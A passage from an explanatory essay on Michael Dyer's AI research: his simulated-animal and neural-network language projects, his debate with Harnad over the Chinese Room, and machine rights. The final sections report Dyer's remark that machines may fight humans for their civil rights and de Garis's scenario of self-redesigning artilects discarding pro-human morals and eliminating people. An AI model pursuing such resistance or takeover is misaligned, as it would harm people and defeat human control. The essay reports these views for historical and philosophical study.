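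Dyer and Nenov also trained DETE on two simplified versions of English. One had words such as "near", "far", "above" and "below", while the other distinguished only the middle of the screen from its edge. DETE learned both ways of dividing the screen, so its designers did not have to supply the word categories. They did give it separate areas for color, shape, size, location and motion, and they hand-programmed the mechanism that directed its attention. DETE's world also did not include social matters such as debt or divorce.

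### Why Dyer turned to simulated animals

An animat is a simulated animal that senses, moves and tries to survive in an artificial environment. In *CS 263C Animat-Based Modeling*, Dyer assigned his graduate students animat tasks that included finding food and mates, avoiding predators, building nests and raising young. Dyer, whose earlier work dealt with stories about divorce, thought AI had underestimated how much intelligence such tasks require.

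Dyer described an animal that is both hungry and thirsty, with food in one place and water in another. The animal has cubs to feed, night is falling, and a predator that may or may not be tired lies between the animal and the food. Dyer wrote in 1994 that animals' skills in sensing, moving and cooperating far surpassed anything AI researchers had produced in a robot.

Animats offered another source of knowledge, simulated evolution. A researcher can encode the design of each animal's neural network in a string of bits that acts as its genes. Animals that survive and mate pass on mixed and slightly altered copies of these genes. The researcher has to design an environment that rewards cooperation, but does not have to work out how the animals should cooperate. Dyer hoped that such simulations might eventually give some insight into the origins of human language, for which there is little or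 no fossil record.

In *The Genesys System*, a UCLA group that included Jefferson, Collins, Dyer and Flowers tested how well evolution could design a program. They placed artificial ants on a crooked, broken trail of 89 squares. Each ant could see only the square in front of it and had 200 steps to cover as much of the trail as possible. A small neural network controlled some ants, and a table of rules controlled the others.

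The group first tried more than a billion random designs of each kind. Among the random rule tables, 41% scored zero, and only about one in 135 million reached the highest score, 81 squares. The group then bred ants in populations of about 65,000. Breeding usually produced a rule table that scored 81 within 20 generations, after about a million ants had been tried. One evolved table covered all 89 squares. The rule tables did slightly better than the networks, but the researchers did not think this would necessarily be true of other tasks.

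Evolution was thus far more efficient than chance, but it did not clearly save human effort. Jefferson and colleagues guessed that a skilled person could design a perfect rule table in an hour or two. They also pointed out that the ants had adapted to one trail and did not need a general ability to follow trails.

### Communication without a reward for communicating

Dyer preferred not to directly reward the behavior he was studying. In an experiment he published with Werner in 1991, simulated females could see nearby males but could not move, while males could move but were blind. Each female's network produced a signal that nearby males could hear, and a male who landed on her square had offspring with her. The program did not reward useful signals themselves, but females evolved to give directions and males evolved to follow them. Groups developed different "dialects", and a partial barrier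 allowed a separate group to survive despite occasional visitors.

Dyer acknowledged that the program had to move newborn animals far from their parents because the animals could not recognize relatives and had offspring without penalty. Otherwise, parents and offspring would have stayed in one place and mated with each other indefinitely. He and Werner then built BioLand, a richer environment with smells, sounds, food and predators. In one experiment there, simulated prairie dogs evolved to flee from hawks and snakes and to form herds.

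Evolution sometimes needed more help. Dyer described experiments by Robert Collins, another UCLA researcher, on ants that leave chemical trails to food. Laying trails and following them are each useless without the other, so Collins forced the ants to lay trails for 1,000 generations and then let them choose. Within another 100 generations, they were both laying and following trails.

Results like this help explain why Dyer did not expect evolution alone to be enough. A string of only 1,000 bits can encode 2<sup>1000</sup> different designs, far too many to search. He therefore recommended starting with networks people had already designed and letting learning and evolution improve them. One possibility was to put networks capable of some human language into a simulated world and see whether they could survive and cooperate. In 1994 he thought even a small group of such networks was still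 years away.

### Building walls in DiscWorld

The DiscWorld project relied more on learning. Its world was a flat space containing colored discs of equal size that simulated agents could build with. In Crabbe's DiscoTech system, agents learned from rewards, from imitation and from watching what happened to others. They had to build, avoid danger, and find food and water.

Their networks contained higher-order connections, in which one signal controls how strongly another passes through. For example, hunger can increase an agent's response to food. Dyer reports that young agents learned to build structures such as walls by watching their parents and inferring what the parents were trying to make. BORIS had needed hand-written plans to make such inferences.

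Panangadan's ConAg system relied more on design. Its agents carried neural maps that served as blueprints for building arbitrary shapes together and repairing them. Dyer briefly describes both systems as successes, but he does not say how often the agents failed or how complicated their buildings became.

### The students' later work

Two of Dyer's last doctoral students, Chao and Jurgens, returned to the problem of words with more than one meaning, which "hot dog" had posed for MARGIE. Chao used probabilities to choose between meanings, and Jurgens studied how to choose when there were few labeled examples to learn from.

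Miikkulainen joined the faculty of the University of Texas at Austin. UT Austin's *Processing Script-Based Stories* traces much of his group's language research to DISCERN, which he worked on under Dyer. He has also worked on evolving neural networks, the subject of tutorial slides on his UT Austin site.

In 2005, Miikkulainen, Peggy Fidelman and the Yale psychiatrist Ralph Hoffman extended DISCERN to stories made of several scripts. In one pair of stories, Bob and John take almost identical flights to Chicago, but Bob then plants a bomb at the airport, while John meets his girlfriend. The new version worked backwards from the last script to compress each story into a fixed-size pattern, which helped it retrieve the right continuation. It also labelled each story as a whole positive, neutral or negative, which was much coarser than BORIS's record of each character's feelings. The researchers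 intended the model as a basis for studying how people process stories, including those who have an impaired ability to do so. In 2010, Uli Grasemann completed a thesis at Texas on a computational model of language in schizophrenia.

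## Machine minds, their treatment and superhuman AI

BORIS could explain why Sarah lost her divorce case, but whether it understood anything about divorce is a separate question. In 1980 the philosopher John Searle argued that no program understands anything just by running, and he used the story programs of Schank's group as his main example. Dyer's *Intentionality and Computationalism* (1990) replied to Searle and to Stevan Harnad, a psychologist then at Princeton, who had accepted part of Searle's argument in 1989.

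Dyer disagreed with Searle and Harnad about intentionality, the property of being about something, and in particular about whether a system knows what it is talking about. He defended computationalism, the view that mind arises from the organization of matter, so that a computer with the right organization would have a mind. He called this a working hypothesis and did not claim to have proved it. Searle and Harnad denied that running the right program is enough for a mind.

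Dyer accepted that a pocket calculator multiplies 7 by 9 without knowing what a number is, but he asked readers to imagine a program called COUNT, built with methods like those of BORIS. It would store facts about numbers, remember the last time it multiplied two of them, and answer questions in English, such as how to tell odd numbers from even ones. Dyer argued that as its answers became more like a person's, people would be less inclined to say that it didn't know what it was doing.

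In *Lost in the hermeneutic hall of mirrors*, Harnad (1990) replied that COUNT added nothing. He compared Dyer to someone who reads a meaning into tea leaves and, when challenged, offers more readings of the same leaves as proof. In his view, a program is more tempting to interpret than tea leaves because people can interpret its symbols consistently. But he argued that if a programmer labels one part of COUNT "knowledge" and another "episodic memory", those labels are only the programmer's own further interpretations.

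Harnad was right about the labels, since BORIS would have run just as well if its builders had named its structure for adultery "X17". But Dyer relied more on the answers COUNT could give than on the names of its parts, so he still needed to show that good answers are evidence of understanding.

### The person in the room

Searle's best-known argument is a thought experiment, the Chinese Room. A person who knows no Chinese sits in a room with books of instructions. People outside pass in notes in Chinese, and the person follows the instructions to write replies that read like a Chinese speaker's, but understands none of the conversation. A computer also just follows instructions, so Searle concluded that it doesn't understand either.

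Dyer first gave a common answer, that the understanding belongs to the whole system of person and books. He imagined thousands of people on a football field, arranged to copy the circuits of a calculator, each raising or lowering a hand according to what their neighbors do. Together they add two numbers, although none of them knows what the crowd is doing.

Searle replied that the person could memorize the books and do all the work in his head. He would then be the whole system, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese.

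Dyer answered with an example from programming. A Lisp interpreter is a program that carries out instructions written in the language Lisp. Suppose someone uses Lisp to write a program that answers English questions about Lisp. If a user asks the program "What is CAR?", it replies that CAR is a function that returns the first element in a list. If the user types the same question directly into the interpreter, the user gets an error message, because the interpreter has no definition for "What". The interpreter carries out every step of the program but can't answer questions about Lisp itself. Dyer thought that Searle's memorizer was in the same position, so nobody should expect him to understand the Chinese conversation.

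Dyer separated the two more clearly by supposing that the person believes in democracy and knows little about China, while the Chinese replies express the views of a well-informed communist. The two personalities might take turns using the brain, occupy different regions of it or merge into a new mind. If they stayed separate, the English speaker would have no special knowledge of the Chinese speaker's mind.

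Dyer also imagined scientists discovering that a tiny creature controls all our neurons by following a rule book it doesn't understand. We would not conclude from this that we had never understood English.

Harnad thought the Chinese room offered a rare way around the problem of other minds. Normally, nobody can check whether another system has a mind without being that system. But if thinking is symbol manipulation, anything that runs the right program has the same mental state. When Searle memorizes the program, he becomes such a system, and he can report that he doesn't understand Chinese. Harnad called this "Searle's Periscope".

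Harnad regarded Dyer's second personality as a restatement of the same hypothesis. Memorizing meaningless symbols might cause boredom or a headache, he wrote, but there was no reason to think it would create another mind. Dyer's list of possible outcomes left out the simplest one, that no new personality appears. Harnad also rejected the comparison with neurons because it assumed that neurons think by manipulating symbols.

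Dyer has the stronger argument if the room is supposed to refute computationalism. A computationalist can hold that running the program produces understanding even if the person running it is unaware of that understanding. But the Lisp example doesn't establish that any program understands. It assumes that the question-answering program knows about Lisp, which Harnad would deny for the same reason he denied it of COUNT.

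### Simulated thought and simulated flight

Searle argued that simulated thinking is not thinking, just as a simulated tornado doesn't knock down buildings. Dyer agreed about tornadoes, which consist of moving air and debris. But he argued that if thinking consists of processing information, a computer that simulates it really is processing information. He compared a mind to a Gothic church, which builders could make from clay, cement or plastic bricks. The arrangement of the bricks makes it Gothic, provided they can bear the weight.

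Dyer did not think that producing the right patterns was enough for intelligence. If someone videotaped all the patterns that an AI program produced and played the tape on a television, the same patterns would appear, but nobody would call the tape intelligent. He reasoned that the tape lacks the physical structure that caused the patterns and so can't generate new ones. A computer running the program has such a structure, because loading a program physically changes the machine's memory circuits.

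Harnad answered that a simulated Gothic church isn't a church, a simulated plane can't fly and a simulated furnace can't heat anything, however well people can interpret their symbols as flying or heating. He called Dyer's argument circular because it amounted to saying that if thinking is symbol manipulation, then thinking is symbol manipulation.

Dyer acknowledged that his reply depends on an assumption. Searle's argument has the same weakness, because it assumes that thought is like a tornado, which a simulation does not reproduce. Simulating some activities also performs them. The people on the football field who simulate a calculator get a real sum, but simulating flight does not make anything fly. The examples of the bricks and the planes do not show whether thinking is more like addition or more like flight.

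Dyer also considered the possibility that thought depends on the chemistry of living cells, as digestion does. He argued that a program could in principle represent every relevant molecule and the laws governing how they interact. If thought depended on still smaller physical details, a computer could simulate those too. He relied on Chris Fields's argument that quantum physics rules out infinitely precise measurement, so a simulation of nature needs only finite precision. Dyer imagined even a computer with 10<sup>16</sup> very fast processors taking a year to simulate a tiny piece of reality for a few of its smallest units of time.

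Harnad granted that a computer can simulate just about everything. He denied that this makes everything a computation, so even a perfect simulation of a brain would not have persuaded him.

### Real sensors and simulated worlds

Harnad's own objection to computationalism concerned symbol grounding, the connection between a system's internal symbols and the things they stand for. Someone trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese would go from one word to other words without ever finding out what any of them refers to.

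Harnad's solution was to give the system transducers, devices that convert one form of energy into another, such as a light-sensitive cell that turns light into electrical signals. Searle can memorize a program, but he can't become a camera by following rules. If a robot's mind depends partly on its transducers, the Chinese Room argument doesn't apply to it.

This led Harnad to propose a stricter test of machine minds. In the Turing Test, a machine must be indistinguishable from a person in written conversation. Dyer described a version in which a panel questions a computer and a person by teletype, and the computer passes if the panel is about evenly divided over which is which. In Harnad's Total Turing Test, a robot must also perceive and act in the world as well as a person does, which includes recognizing, handling and describing real objects.

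Dyer thought the ordinary test was enough because the panel could ask about physical experience, such as how an apple feels when you rub it against your cheek, or how the sound changes when you cup your hand and hit the bathwater faster. He argued that to answer, a computer would need to control a robot body, simulate one or imagine the action from memory. He considered such questions a better test than watching a robot move. Dogs and cats move superbly, but in his view they lack intentionality because they don't know that they know things.

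Language models trained largely on text can now answer many questions of this kind. This supports Dyer's claim that a system without a body can describe bodily experience, but Harnad's objection applies to the models' answers as much as to COUNT's.

Dyer also denied that grounding required real objects. The word "chair" could be connected to internal representations of legs, wood, and splinters that pierce skin. A system that used these representations as a person does would understand chairs equally well, even if its memory of seeing one was artificial. Alternatively, a computer could simulate both the robot and its surroundings. As the simulated robot moved around a room, the program would calculate the signals that real eyes and limbs would send and pass them to the robot's simulated brain.

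Harnad argued that a simulated environment could provide only simulated grounding. He required a causal connection to real objects, because an observer can read a mere correspondence into a program. He also thought Dyer had the difficulty backwards. He argued that it is easy to explain how a system knows that it feels or sees once it can do so at all, and that the hard question is whether it has any experience.

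Harnad's standard would exclude much of the work at Dyer's laboratory. DETE learned the word "circle" from shapes on a small artificial screen, and the animats used simulated senses to find simulated food.

### The exchange in *Think*

The two men returned to the subject in *Think*, a journal of a Dutch institute for language technology and AI. Harnad now gave more weight to analog systems, which operate directly through physical quantities. Dyer's *Computationalism, Neural Networks and Minds, Analog or Otherwise* used the example of water flowing downhill. To find where the water settles, one can shape some ground, pour water on it and let gravity move it. A simulation of this will never be wet, but Dyer asked whether the real water could organize itself in any way that a sufficiently detailed simulation could not. He hoped that simulating a mind would not require going down to the quantum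 level.

He also explained why his move to neural networks had not changed his position. A symbol in traditional AI might stand for a whole proposition, while a symbol in a connectionist model more often stands for a single neuron. Dyer saw this as a disagreement about how much detail is needed to describe a mind. To his knowledge, both schools were strongly committed to computationalism.

Dyer then raised two problems for Harnad's view of sensors. If someone unplugged the eyes and other sensors of a machine that could read and understand their debate, Harnad would apparently have to say that it had lost its mind. And if someone connected such a machine to a virtual world, it would have a world to perceive without any physical sensors.

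In *Harnad responds*, Harnad accepted part of the second example. A real robot that could pass the Total Turing Test would have a mind by his standards, whether its surroundings were real or virtual. He did not accept this for a virtual robot in a virtual world, where there would be only symbols for people to interpret.

This narrowed the dispute, since Harnad no longer needed the objects around the robot to be real, only its sensors and the energy reaching them. But a computer behind those sensors could receive exactly the same signals from a simulation, and it is hard to see why the source of the signals should decide whether the computer has a mind. Harnad's best answer dates from 1990, when he doubted that a successful robot would be a computer with sensors attached and expected most of its work to be nonsymbolic.

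Dyer wrote less about the unplugged machine. He required only that a machine be able to pass the test, and it might keep that ability while its eyes were disconnected, but he also wrote that real energy had to reach its sensors.

Dyer concluded that without better arguments the two sides were essentially disagreeing about the definition of mind. Harnad rejected this, saying he didn't define mind, because everyone knows what it is like to have one. He also saw no reason to treat thought differently from movement or heat, which a simulation doesn't produce. Thought is harder to check because only the thinker can observe it.

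### Civil rights and the treatment of machines

Dyer ended his 1990 paper by discussing how people would treat such machines. Once systems behave as if they know what they are talking about, he wrote, they will either convince people to accept them or "have to fight humans for their civil rights". He compared resistance to machine minds with resistance to Copernicus and Darwin, whose theories had also made people seem less special. He called the belief that only brains can have intentionality "cognitive vitalism", after the old idea that living things contain a life force.

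Dyer's practical advice was that if a computer acts as if it knows what it is talking about, people should treat it as though it does. He thought this would keep them from mistreating alien forms of intelligence, including machines and beings from other solar systems.

Computationalism alone doesn't justify this advice. It holds that a system's organization makes it a mind, while Dyer's rule relies on behavior, which is what people can observe. His own videotape example shows that behavior doesn't guarantee organization, because the tape produces the same patterns as the program without being organized like it.

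The tape would soon fail a Turing Test, since it can't answer a new question. A harder case is an imaginary machine that stores a suitable reply for every conversation possible within an hour. There are too many such conversations for anyone to build it, but it would pass an hour-long test just by looking up answers, and a computationalist could consistently deny that it had a mind.

Dyer therefore also needed the premise that, in practice, only a system with the right organization could keep up an open-ended, humanlike conversation. He came close to stating it when he wrote that only the underlying physical structure could generate an unlimited variety of new patterns. The premise is plausible, but it is a claim about which machines people can build, and it could be false even if computationalism is true.

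The rule also needs a moral premise. COUNT might know a great deal about numbers but be unable to suffer, and it is unclear what mistreating it would then involve. Dyer included the perception of pain in his description of mind, but the only test in his rule is whether a system acts as if it knows what it is talking about. A dog would fail that test, yet most people think a dog can be mistreated. Dyer did not set out what people would owe to a machine with a mind, although his student John Reeves was working on a program that made moral judgments about characters in stories.

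His advice makes more sense as a precaution. When people can't tell whether a machine has a mind, they may prefer to risk being considerate to an object than to risk abusing someone. That choice also has drawbacks, which Dyer doesn't weigh in his paper. For instance, people might refuse to shut down a harmful program because they wrongly believe it is conscious.

In practice, Harnad's view on this point was close to Dyer's. Harnad wrote that once a robot had the full range of human abilities, "the only thing left is trust". Both men would thus have accepted that such a robot had a mind, based on what it could do. They would have disagreed about a computer that could only converse.

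### Artilects

Dyer's 1990 paper concerns machine minds in general and does not discuss machines far more intelligent than people. A search found no later writing by him on superhuman AI, though some may exist. The newest work listed on his page in dblp, an online computer science bibliography, is a 2009 article with his former student Anand Panangadan about construction in a simulated environment.

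In *The 21st. Century Artilect*, the AI researcher Hugo de Garis (1990) used the word "artilect", short for "artificial intellect", for a machine that might become far more intelligent than people. He wrote the essay in May 1989 and expected such machines to be possible within one or two human generations. Their electronic signals would travel about a million times faster than signals between neurons, and they could add components without the limits that genes place on a brain.

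De Garis was most concerned about artilects that redesigned themselves. They would try random changes and keep the ones that worked, and each improvement could make the next one faster. People would not be intelligent enough to predict the results. Even if the first artilects had a moral code that favored people, later changes might remove it. If materials ran short, artilects might decide to get rid of humans, much as people kill mosquitoes or cattle without qualms.

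He predicted a bitter political conflict between "Cosmists", who would let artilects evolve freely, and "Terras", who would try to keep humans dominant on Earth. He doubted governments could enforce a ban in time, because each military power would fear its rivals were building smarter machines.

Dyer warned that people might mistreat machines, while de Garis, who did not cite him, feared that machines might harm people. A machine could outplan people and compete with them for materials without having any experiences, so the danger de Garis described doesn't depend on who was right about the Chinese Room. But if artilects did have minds, it would be harder to decide whether to shut them down or stop them from changing themselves.
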